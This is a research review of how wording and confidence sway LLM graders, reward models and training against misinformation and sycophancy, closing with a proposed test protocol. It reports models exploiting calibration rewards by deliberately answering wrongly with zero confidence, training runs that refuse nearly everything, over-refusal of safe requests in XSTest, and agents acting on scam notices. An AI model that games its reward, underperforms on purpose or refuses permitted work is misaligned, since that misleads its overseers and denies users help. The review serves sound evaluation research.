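Hedges in GPT-4's correct answers led Llama 3 8B to switch 47.4% of its verdicts, 47.3% in one direction and 0.1% in the other. A bias produces this kind of one-sided switching. Strengtheners led GPT-4 Turbo to switch 3.8% of its verdicts, split evenly between the two directions, so its accuracy didn't change. That looks more like instability than bias, and the total rate alone would not distinguish the two.

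The graders had the reference answer, so hedges gave them no useful information about whether the chatbot was right. The penalty for hedging is therefore hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence. It is partly excusable because some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", sound like a refusal to answer.

Hedges also affected choices between two answers. Llama 3 8B picked the correct answer 77.0% of the time when both were neutral, but 46.8% when only the correct one was hedged. Under the same change, GPT-4o's rate fell from 93.3% to 88.3%. In a separate comparison graded by Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers cut that to 22.8%.

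Strengtheners and hedges made almost no difference to how accurately people did the main task. Three groups of three people each graded 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% on neutral answers, 87.3% on answers with strengtheners and 87.0% on hedged answers.

All five graders date from 2024 or earlier, and the difference between the two Llama models suggests that stronger graders may be less affected. But GPT-4o, one of the best models of its time, still rejected many hedged answers.

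### Newer tests

A multilingual follow-up found that the penalty for hedging can come from badly written test items. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, another model from 2024, to grade short answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In a pilot with 80 answers, the model accepted 95% of the correct plain answers and 60% of the correct hedged ones. Some of the Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous. After the researchers rewrote the templates and expanded the test to 5,120 answers, the model accepted 99.8% of the correct plain answers and 99.9% of the correct hedged ones.

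The questions were easy and the grader again had reference answers, so this result doesn't rule out a penalty on harder material. A preference for plain answers also reappeared when the grader compared two answers, although it could have declared a tie.

| Pair of answers (1,280 of each kind) | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
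| Plain incorrect, hedged correct | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The grader almost never chose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one. But style can still matter a great deal in training as a tie-breaker. If a model already answers most questions correctly, most comparisons will be between two correct answers, and style will decide nearly all of those.

More recent graders can make the opposite mistake and give hedges too little weight. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the style, while others made the claims broader or stronger. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The researchers set each grader's cut-off so that edits that shouldn't change the verdict changed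 at most 10% of its verdicts.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different register | No | 5.3% |
| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |
| Hedge removed | Yes | 21.0% |
| Intensifier added | Yes | 23.5% |
| Quantifier strengthened, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |

Here the hedges were part of the claim, because "may improve performance" needs less evidence than "improves performance". A grader that misses this difference won't penalize hedging, but it also won't stop a model from dropping a hedge that the evidence requires. The graders varied widely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 responding to 56% of the edits that mattered and Llama 4 Scout to 9%.

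Style also affects graders more than it affects people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five models chose answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain text with the same content 73–97% of the time. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added stock remarks, including appeals to authority or majority opinion, to otherwise identical answers. The graders' scores fell by 0.57 to 1.56 points, depending on the type of remark, while human ratings changed by at most 0.3 points.

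### Reward models trained on truth

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Training adjusts their scores so that the following formula predicts which answer wins:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If adding a hedge costs an answer one point, the model expects the plain version to win 73% of the time.

Fulay and colleagues tested what such a model learns when it is meant to learn only truth. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, FEVER, the science questions in SciQ, and their own set of machine-written true and false statements. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the models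 scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap usually grew with model size.

Political content in the training data can't easily explain this. The researchers found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and removed what they found before training. The models therefore took something they had learned from ordinary facts and applied it to opinions, which nobody had intended.

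Style was an obvious possible explanation for the reward models' political lean. If words such as "not" were more common in both falsehoods and right-leaning statements, a reward model could penalise both for their wording. To check this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on sequences of one to three words from each dataset. On the machine-written facts, the classifier leaned the same way as the reward models, so style may well explain the result there. On the other three datasets, the classifier's preferences had no clear relationship to those of the reward models.

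This leaves the cause unknown. Short word sequences miss subtler features of style, such as the overall tone of a sentence. The political statements also differ in content, and the lean varied by topic: it was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and reversed on taxes and the death penalty. A general preference for one side's tone would not obviously produce that pattern. Another explanation is that a model might have learned in pretraining that people who state scientific facts correctly also tend to hold certain views. Rewarding the facts could then raise the scores of those views, much as Joshi and colleagues' account of truthful personas would predict.

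A pretrained Pythia model doesn't produce rewards, so there is also no score from before training to compare with. Training the same models on the same examples with shuffled labels would be a useful control. If the lean remained, learning to separate true from false couldn't have caused it.

### Reward models and hedges

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested hedges directly on five reward models built from human preferences. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." In their view, a good reward model should rank the answers in this order:

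1. Correct and plain
2. Correct and hedged
3. Incorrect and hedged
4. Incorrect and plain

All five models reversed the last two, preferring a plain wrong answer to a hedged one. Hedging the correct answer also lowered their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. Unlike the graders in EMBER, these models had no reference answer, so a hedge might have been weak evidence of error. But that can't justify preferring a plain wrong answer to a hedged one, since both are equally wrong.

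The penalty was fairly easy to reduce. The researchers averaged a model's activations on hedged answers, subtracted the average on plain ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a "hedging direction" p. They then removed that direction from the activations h of any new answer:

h without hedging = h − (p · h) p

Afterwards, the models preferred plain answers when they could already answer the question correctly and preferred hedged answers when they got it wrong. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The bias against hedges therefore seems largely separate from what the models know, as it would be if it were a shortcut.

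Correcting a bias can also reverse it. An older reward model favoured long answers. Developers of several newer models had tried to remove that preference, and these models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer higher than a wordy correct one. Scores also correlated weakly with how much a text resembled the writing of particular language models.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also found that strong reward models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several biases. Fein and colleagues didn't test whether models trained with these reward models develop the same biases.

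### Human raters

The dislike of hedges may start with the people whose preferences reward models learn. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several chatbots to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They also marked more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

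Models trained on labels from such raters would learn the same mistake. However, the chatbots wrote a new answer for each tone, so the answers differed in more than tone. The cautious ones tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims.

Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with the overall quality scores that another group of crowdworkers gave. This doesn't establish causation, because a confident tone may be warranted when an answer is good. The researchers also found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained on human preferences with reinforcement learning, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same level of quality. They called this preliminary evidence because the two models differed in other ways.

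Later work suggests that the problem goes beyond paid raters. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on overconfident models in several languages. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that a classifier using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and the number of hedges, could predict 67.4% of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers in MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of those features may correlate with real quality, so the result may not be entirely due to bias.

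People ignored hedges in EMBER, but they had the reference answer. Hosking's crowdworkers had to find the errors themselves, which takes much more effort. Raters probably rely on tone mainly when checking is hard.

### Rewards based on checked facts

Another option is to reward a model for claims that are supported by evidence. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used an automatic fact-checker that splits each answer into claims, searches the web and uses a language model to judge whether the results support each claim. They found that a model rewarded only for the share of supported claims learned to write short, vague answers. When they also rewarded detail, the model could drift off topic. When asked who Leon Wildes is, one model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

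Their final reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims, F is the number of those claims that the evidence supports, and λ and μ set the weights of detail and overall quality. On six benchmarks, the share of supported claims rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and answers contained 23% more supported facts.

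Amatya and colleagues saw much smaller changes when they reproduced the method, but they trained for only a tenth as many steps. In their version, 36% of the biographies contained true claims that didn't answer the question. The first part of the reward encourages this. An answer with 5 supported claims out of 10 scores 5/11, or 0.45, and adding 10 true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 15/21, or 0.71.

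Checking facts should weaken the effect of tone, because web pages about Leon Wildes stay the same however confidently the model writes about him. But style can still affect the last part of the reward. If two answers contain the same facts, the first two parts are equal, and a language model's preference determines which answer scores higher. GPT-4o-mini chose the plain answer almost every time in such cases.

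The fact-checker also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers in the reproduction checked 300 of its verdicts by hand. Where the two agreed, the fact-checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It treats a true claim with no evidence online like a false one, so training could discourage a model from stating obscure truths. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points, a bigger change than any of the training methods made. Testing the fact-checker on plain and hedged versions of the same claims could show whether style contributes to the wrong rejections.

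Some methods base the reward on another learned grader's scores rather than directly on the facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a small "truthfulness reward model" on claims that have already been checked, then uses it to score new claims from 0 to 1. Like any classifier, this model could learn to score claims by their wording rather than their truth.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

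A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Rewards for calibration pay a model to be open about its doubts, so they might offset a grader's dislike of hedges. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence with each answer and uses

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right.

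| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

A model gets the highest average reward by being honest. For an honest model, that average is the square of its chance of being right, so it also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Small changes to this reward can make it exploitable. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rewards a model can exploit. Without its first term, the reward depends only on calibration, so a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly with 0% confidence. Doubling the penalty causes a similar problem on hard questions. With a 25% chance of being right, an honest attempt then scores −0.125 on average, while a deliberate error with 0% confidence scores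 0. In the paper's experiments, models trained with exploitable rewards sometimes behaved this way.

Rewards for not answering can simply make a model more cautious. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. Answering therefore scores higher on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The published model declined most questions on one benchmark, and some of the training runs in the reproduction ended with the model refusing nearly everything.

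Stated confidence is also a crude signal. Even after calibration training, models tend to state the same few confidence values whether their answers are right or wrong, according to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026). *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model's confidence can vary between responses that give the same answer. The paper proposes rewarding the model when its correct responses agree with one another and its incorrect ones don't.

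All of these rewards need something to decide whether an answer is correct, and a biased grader would undermine them. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, but the grader rejects half of its correct hedged answers. With the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the highest average reward the model can get is 0.64 for plain answers and 0.16 for hedged ones. The model would learn to avoid hedging, and to state the probability that the grader will approve rather than the probability that it is right. Tone has no effect when a program can compare the answer with a stored solution, as in much of mathematics, but longer answers about the world still need a grader that can read them.

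## Models tested before and after training against misinformation

Researchers have to test the same model before and after training to learn how the training changes its judgment of other people's claims. They can't infer this from a grader's preference for confident answers. Several teams have run such tests, mostly with training meant to make models reject falsehoods or stand by correct answers.

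### The case for immunizing models

Raza and colleagues call their method model immunization, by analogy with vaccines. They argue that deleting false claims from the training data isn't enough, because models also learn from web text how misinformation sounds. A model may answer a factual question correctly and still repeat the falsehood when a prompt words it persuasively. They therefore want to train models on falsehoods clearly marked as false. The patterns they want models to reject include hedged assertions, false presuppositions, invented citations, emotive language and false balance ("While most scientists say X, others argue Y").

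The researchers fine-tuned four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. False claims about politics, health and science, with their corrections, made up 5% of the examples. The rest were 30,609 ordinary questions with correct answers. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the models also rejected many more falsehoods, as described earlier. For one model, Mistral 7B, the researchers also varied the share of false claims, which they call the dose.

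| Dose | TruthfulQA accuracy | False claims rejected | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

In the training data, every claim that the model had to respond to was false, and the truthful examples were answers to questions. A model could therefore learn to reject any claim put to it, whatever its content or style.

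That habit would also explain why the training carried over to new subjects. A model trained only on false health claims rejected 84.2% of new false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. Raza and colleagues see this as a sign that the model learned general patterns of misinformation, but a model that had just become stricter would also reject false claims on new subjects.

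The gain on TruthfulQA is better evidence of improvement, since strictness alone doesn't help a model find the right answer. But TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation about four times as often as its false ones, and corrections of false claims probably contain many negations too, so some of the gain may come from learning to favor negations.

Whether training improved the models' d′ depends on the missing figures for true claims. If we count every claim a model didn't reject as accepted, training cut the acceptance of false claims from about 54% to 24%. If the untrained models accepted 80% of true claims, the trained models would have to accept more than 51% of them for d′ to have improved.

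Raza and colleagues also don't report how many of their false claims were hedged, or whether the trained models rejected hedged claims more often than plain ones. So the experiment doesn't show whether the models learned to distrust phrases such as "some experts believe". The researchers acknowledge the risk that a model will refuse legitimate requests that resemble misinformation. For example, a model trained on false health claims might refuse to discuss vaccines.

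The psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko propose a different kind of immunization in a 2026 commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, they suggest fine-tuning a model on false health claims while a system prompt tells it to produce misinformation. They expect this to improve the model's understanding of health misinformation and make it more likely to answer truthfully or push back on falsehoods when it is later prompted to be helpful. If the false claims in the training data share a style, the model might learn to treat that style as a sign of misinformation, so this method needs the same check on true claims.

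### Warnings and examples in the prompt

Kanaan and colleagues tested both prompts and fine-tuning. In the prompting study, three models rated the credibility of 250 machine-written narratives labelled as misinformation and 250 pieces of genuine information based on guidance from public agencies. Before the ratings, the researchers added messages, including warnings and examples of misinformation. The table gives the AUC, then the change in the response criterion c. A positive change means the model became stricter.

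| Added message | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| Warning | 0.816 (+0.09) | 0.713 (+0.14) | 0.750 (+0.35) |
| Warning with fact-checked examples | 0.827 (−0.02) | 0.675 (−0.28) | 0.707 (+0.04) |
| Warning with machine-written examples | 0.683 (+0.12) | 0.674 (+0.31) | 0.759 (+0.38) |
| General call for scepticism | 0.789 (0.00) | 0.672 (−0.04) | 0.821 (+1.36) |
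| Unrelated message | 0.679 (+0.14) | 0.671 (+0.28) | 0.710 (+0.37) |

Some prompts improved discrimination, including the plain warning for Gemma and Llama and the call for scepticism for GPT-OSS. But the machine-written examples made Llama and GPT-OSS stricter, moving c by more than 0.3, while barely changing their AUC. An unrelated message had nearly the same effect, so much of the added strictness did not come from learning about misinformation.

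The figures for Llama warrant caution. Its average ratings didn't fall when the researchers added the unrelated message or the machine-written examples, so the change in c must depend on the cut-off between acceptance and rejection.

A larger problem is that most of the narratives labelled as misinformation were true or unverifiable, according to the audit described earlier. The AUC therefore measures how well a model separates machine-written narratives from official guidance, not falsehood from truth. GPT-OSS's average rating of the narratives fell from 5.80 to 4.45 out of 7 after the call for scepticism. If the audit is representative, the model mostly lowered its ratings of text that was true or unverifiable.

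Style may be part of the reason. In a separate analysis, Kanaan and colleagues compared paragraphs that two models wrote when asked for misinformation with paragraphs the same models wrote under neutral instructions. Vague phrases such as "many residents", "some experts" and "in recent months" appeared about once or twice per paragraph in the misinformation and never in the neutral text. These phrases are close to the hedged assertions on Raza and colleagues' list. A model trained to reject such narratives could learn to reject vague wording even in true statements. That would be partly justified, because vague statements are harder to check.

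Warnings don't always make models reject true information. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a one-sentence warning on groups of models that debated a question and then voted. When every model had seen a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. With a true passage or no passage, accuracy changed by −6 to +3 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

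### Ratings and actions

Kanaan and colleagues also studied what models do with false notices, such as a message asking for a payment or announcing a new location for an event. Each model first rated the notice's credibility, then received simulated tools and a user's request to act on the notice. The five models carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower out of 7.

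A warning made four of the five models act on fewer false notices. The table covers three of them, and the figures for the fourth, Gemini, appeared earlier.

| | Harmful actions: no warning | Harmful: warning | Legitimate actions: no warning | Legitimate: warning | d′: no warning | d′: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
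| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% | 1.7 | 1.4 |

By this calculation, none of these models got better at choosing which notices to act on. The d′ values are imprecise because the rates for legitimate actions are close to 100%, where a few notices can change d′ a lot. But as with Gemini, the warning made the models' credibility ratings better at separating false notices from genuine ones.

Another experiment changed only the style of the false notices. GPT-4o rewrote 395 notices to add signs of a scam, such as spelling mistakes, a generic greeting, urgent wording and too many capital letters, but kept every claim, link and requested action. Two people judged that 55 of 60 sampled rewrites preserved the meaning.

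The rewrites lowered the average credibility rating by 0.96 points on the seven-point scale but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. Even when a model rated a rewritten notice 1 or 2, it carried out the harmful action 64.6% of the time. Style therefore affected these models' credibility ratings much more than their actions. These models had no training against misinformation.

The researchers left the genuine notices unchanged, so we don't know whether scam-like wording would lower the ratings of those notices by the same amount. A real message from a school can contain spelling mistakes and an urgent deadline.

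### Fine-tuning on false notices

In the fine-tuning study, Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on a separate set of 249 false and 249 genuine notices. They trained the models to take no action on false notices and to reply to each with the same sentence, which called the message a likely falsehood or scam. They also trained control models for just as long on genuine notices alone, to separate the effect of the false notices from that of practising with the tools.

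They then tested the models on 203 genuine requests and 204 real attacks, which came from fact-checked claims and fraudulent text messages. In the results below, the models rated each notice before acting, and the figures for trained models are averages over three training runs.

| | Harmful actions | Legitimate actions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 77.5% | 97.5% | 1.2 |
| Llama, genuine notices only | 97.2% | 99.5% | 0.7 |
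| Llama, false and genuine notices | 27.3% | 96.6% | 2.4 |
| Gemma, untrained | 86.8% | 97.5% | 0.8 |
| Gemma, genuine notices only | 98.7% | 99.3% | 0.2 |
| Gemma, false and genuine notices | 15.5% | 83.9% | 2.0 |

The warning only made the models stricter, but this training also greatly improved how well they distinguished attacks from genuine requests, although Gemma refused about one genuine request in six. The benefit looks larger compared with the control models (70 points for Llama) than with the untrained model (50 points) because the controls were more willing to act.

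The protection was weaker when the researchers didn't ask for a credibility rating first. Llama acted on 70.9% of the attacks, compared with 97.9% for its control, but this result varied so much between training runs that the true effect could be zero. Gemma acted on 43.8%, compared with 98.7% for its control. Both models still carried out at least 99% of the genuine requests. The training examples contained no rating question, so asking it seems to strengthen the protection.

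Adding a prompt with a warning and examples to the trained models reduced harmful actions further, to 12.9% for Llama and 7.4% for Gemma, but legitimate actions also fell, to 76.0% and 71.6%. By my calculation from these rates, d′ fell to about 1.8 for Llama and stayed at about 2.0 for Gemma, so the prompt made the models stricter but no better at telling harmful actions from legitimate ones.

In the paper's sample pair, the false notice is urgent and threatening. It announces that a university is closing immediately and says students will lose their financial aid unless they reapply by 5 p.m. The genuine notice calmly reminds students that they can register for a volunteer fair. If other pairs differ in the same way, a model could do well in training by refusing to act on urgent messages.

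The test may not show whether a model is refusing messages just because they are urgent, because the researchers produced the test's genuine notices by the same procedure as those in the training data. A model that did this would catch many real attacks and accept most of these notices. It would wrongly reject a genuine notice of an emergency closure and accept a calmly worded scam, but the researchers didn't test those cases separately.

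Judging by style may be reasonable here. The university is fictional, so the model can't check the notice against anything it knows, and real scams often use urgency. A request for a password or payment is also a warning sign, unrelated to style. The experiment shows that training can teach models to distinguish attacks from genuine requests, but it doesn't show which of these signs they use.

### Instruction tuning

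Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, compared four base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. As in EoBench, this comparison tests training with many aims besides truthfulness. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions, then added a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. They measured

susceptibility = share of the questions a model first answered correctly on which it switched to the paragraph's wrong answer

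Tuning changed whose statements the models followed. The chat format marks each message as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model itself. On one set of questions, the base version of Llama 3 8B adopted the wrong answer 66.4% of the time when the paragraph came from the assistant and 52.3% when it came from the user. After tuning, the rates were 47.0% for the assistant and 77.3% for the user. Three of the four models became most susceptible to the user's messages.

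Each false paragraph relied on logical argument, appeals to credibility or appeals to emotion. This allows a rough comparison of how much style mattered before and after tuning. The table shows susceptibility on TruthfulQA questions when the user supplied the paragraph.

| | Base: credibility | Base: emotion | Tuned: credibility | Tuned: emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.8% | 18.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
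| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4% | 18.8% | 67.8% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.3% | 22.8% | 52.3% | 40.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 20.7% | 65.5% | 55.0% |

Tuning made the models accept more falsehoods of both kinds, but narrowed the gap between the two kinds from 18–26 points to 9–12. The gap narrowed in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set and stayed the same in the other. So this kind of training seems to have made models less sensitive to the difference between the two kinds of appeal, which is the opposite of the worry that it teaches them to judge claims by style. However, the paragraphs differed in content as well as tone, and the prompts for base and tuned models had different formats.

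Han and colleagues also tried telling models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On one question set, this warning reduced susceptibility by about 69% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-4o mini. It made little difference to the four open models. All the documents were false, so these results don't show whether the warning also made GPT-4o ignore accurate documents.

### When models reject corrections

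Training a model to stand by its answers can make it reject true information. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two models debate trivia questions and scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to. They used these scores to train some models only to resist wrong answers, and others to accept right ones as well. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column uses a benchmark in which another speaker argues for a falsehood over several turns.

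| Training | Kept a right answer when challenged | Accepted a correct answer from the other speaker | Adopted a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% |

A developer who looked only at the last column would choose the model trained to resist, which rejected most correct answers from the other speaker. It also kept slightly fewer of its own correct answers than the untrained model, and in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer questions at all. The balanced model did better than the untrained one on all three measures.

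The researchers also examined what made Llama 3.1 8B change its answer after balanced training. They predicted its changes from several factors, including how confident each speaker sounded and the probability the model assigned to each answer. Only the probabilities of the two answers were statistically significant. Those two factors alone predicted 95.9% of the decisions correctly, compared with 96.4% for all the factors together.

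This is encouraging because it suggests that, after training, a model's answers can depend on its stored knowledge rather than on how confident a speaker sounds. But Stengel-Eskin and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis on the untrained model or on the one trained only to resist. They also didn't test the same answer stated with different levels of confidence, so they could have missed a small effect of wording.

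Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar side effect when they trained four models not to give in to users. In their test, a user suggested a wrong answer if the model had answered correctly, and the model received accurate evidence if it had answered wrongly. The training made three of the four models give in less often on all four question sets. In 9 of those 12 pairings of model and question set, the model also became worse at correcting its mistakes when given evidence.

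The researchers presented the evidence either as "a reference note" or after the words "I think". Before training, all four models corrected fewer mistakes when the evidence followed "I think", by 7 to 15 percentage points on average. Training against pressure from users had the following effects on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Questions | Change in corrections: reference note | Change in corrections: "I think" |
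|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.1 points | −3.0 points |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | +9.6 points | +11.3 points |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −53.7 points | −48.9 points |
| Arithmetic problems (AQuA) | −18.3 points | −53.2 points |

The arithmetic result looks much like a style shortcut. In the test, the user's wrong suggestions begin "I think the answer is", and the training examples seem to have used the same wording. A model trained on those examples could learn to distrust messages that start with "I think", and then reject a correct explanation that starts that way.

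The other results are inconsistent, though. The two versions changed by similar amounts on Llama's other three question sets, and results for other models went in both directions. "I think" also presents the evidence as the user's own view, so the model may have been responding to the source rather than to the hedge.

Another experiment used a hedge much like the one in the first section's examples. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a user offer the right answer, followed by "I am not sure". It found that training models only to be sceptical of users can make them reject such corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards useful steps of reasoning, accepted between 64.8% and 79.6% of the corrections. The experiment had no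 version without the hedge, so we can't tell how many corrections the models rejected because the user sounded unsure.

One way to avoid these problems is to use the same wording for true and false claims. In the training prompts for *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a user states an answer with "I believe" and asks whether it is correct. Each question appears in two prompts, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The model has to agree with the first and correct the second, so it can't get both right by relying on the wording or by always disagreeing.

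Balanced data don't always solve the problem. Ma and colleagues trained models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence, but the two abilities failed to improve together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set. They also found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change one without the other.

### The missing comparison

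No known study has tested true and false claims in the same set of styles both before and after truthfulness training, though some experiments have made part of that comparison.

| Experiment | Tested before and after training? | True information included? | Style varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Kanaan and colleagues, scam cues | No | Unchanged genuine notices only | False notices only |
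| Kanaan and colleagues, fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, along with content |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Accurate evidence only |

Kanaan and colleagues came close to testing whether training makes models judge by style, since they had trained models as well as fake notices rewritten in a different style. But they tried the rewritten notices only on untrained models and didn't rewrite the genuine ones, so we can't tell whether the genuine requests that Gemma refused after training were the ones that sounded most like scams.

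## How to test a model for the problem

Researchers already have most of the methods they need to compare a model's use of style before and after truthfulness training. The protocol below is a proposal that combines them. In outline, a tester would:

1. collect pairs of true and false claims, half of them familiar to the model and half not;
2. write each claim in five styles, and have people check that the factual content stays the same;
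3. test the model on every version before and after training, along with a control model trained on the same amount of unrelated data;
4. calculate d′ and the response criterion c separately for each style.

### Choosing the claims

Each false claim should differ from a true one by as few words as possible, so that subject and vocabulary don't give away the answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to check ten existing datasets. The researchers edited test items just enough to change the right answer, keeping most of the wording and therefore any shortcuts in it. In a dataset of sentences about photographs, for example, they changed "two" dogs to "three". Models scored 5 to 26 points lower on the edited items. In the four datasets where they also tested people, human scores fell by less than 7 points, so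 the edited items weren't simply much harder.

A contrast set is a group of these near-identical items. Gardner and colleagues define consistency as the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. On the photograph dataset, a model with 76% accuracy on the original items had a consistency of only 30%. In the crossed test, a set would contain ten items, a true claim and its false twin in each of the five styles. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right in only 35% of sets. Consistency is therefore most useful for comparing the same model before and after training.

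Testers should write the claims before they look at any model's answers, or the test will be tailored to one model's quirks. They shouldn't rely on adding "not" to make claims false, as FEVER's annotators often did. They can use a text-only baseline to check whether the wording still predicts the answer, and a method like Audit-Prune to remove the pairs that cause this.

To sort claims by familiarity, testers can ask the model pairs of yes/no questions like those in EoBench, with no other claim in the prompt. A fact is familiar if the model answers both questions correctly every time, and unfamiliar otherwise. Each fact should have only one right answer. Du and colleagues dropped facts with several, because the claim that Benjamin Franklin was a dentist doesn't contradict the fact that he was a politician.

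Testers should do this sorting before truthfulness training and keep the same groups afterward. They should also word the sorting questions differently from the test items. Otherwise, claims the model happened to get right in one wording would make that wording look easier. They should keep all the test claims out of the training data.

### What a test of needless refusals adds

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for a similar problem, in which models refuse harmless requests because the wording sounds dangerous. It contains 250 safe requests, such as how to kill time at an airport, and 200 unsafe ones that differ from them by small edits. The table shows how often models fully refused.

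| Model | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

Llama 2 with its system prompt would look like the best model if the test used only the unsafe requests, and Mistral without a prompt would look best if the test used only the safe ones. Using both shows that the safety prompt made Mistral more willing to refuse and also better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, since d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.5. Tests of truth judgments need both kinds of item for the same reason.

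Röttger and colleagues also divided the safe requests into ten types. Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 96% of questions about violence in safe contexts such as video games, but only 12% of questions about public figures and institutions. An average would have hidden this difference, so the crossed test should report each style separately.

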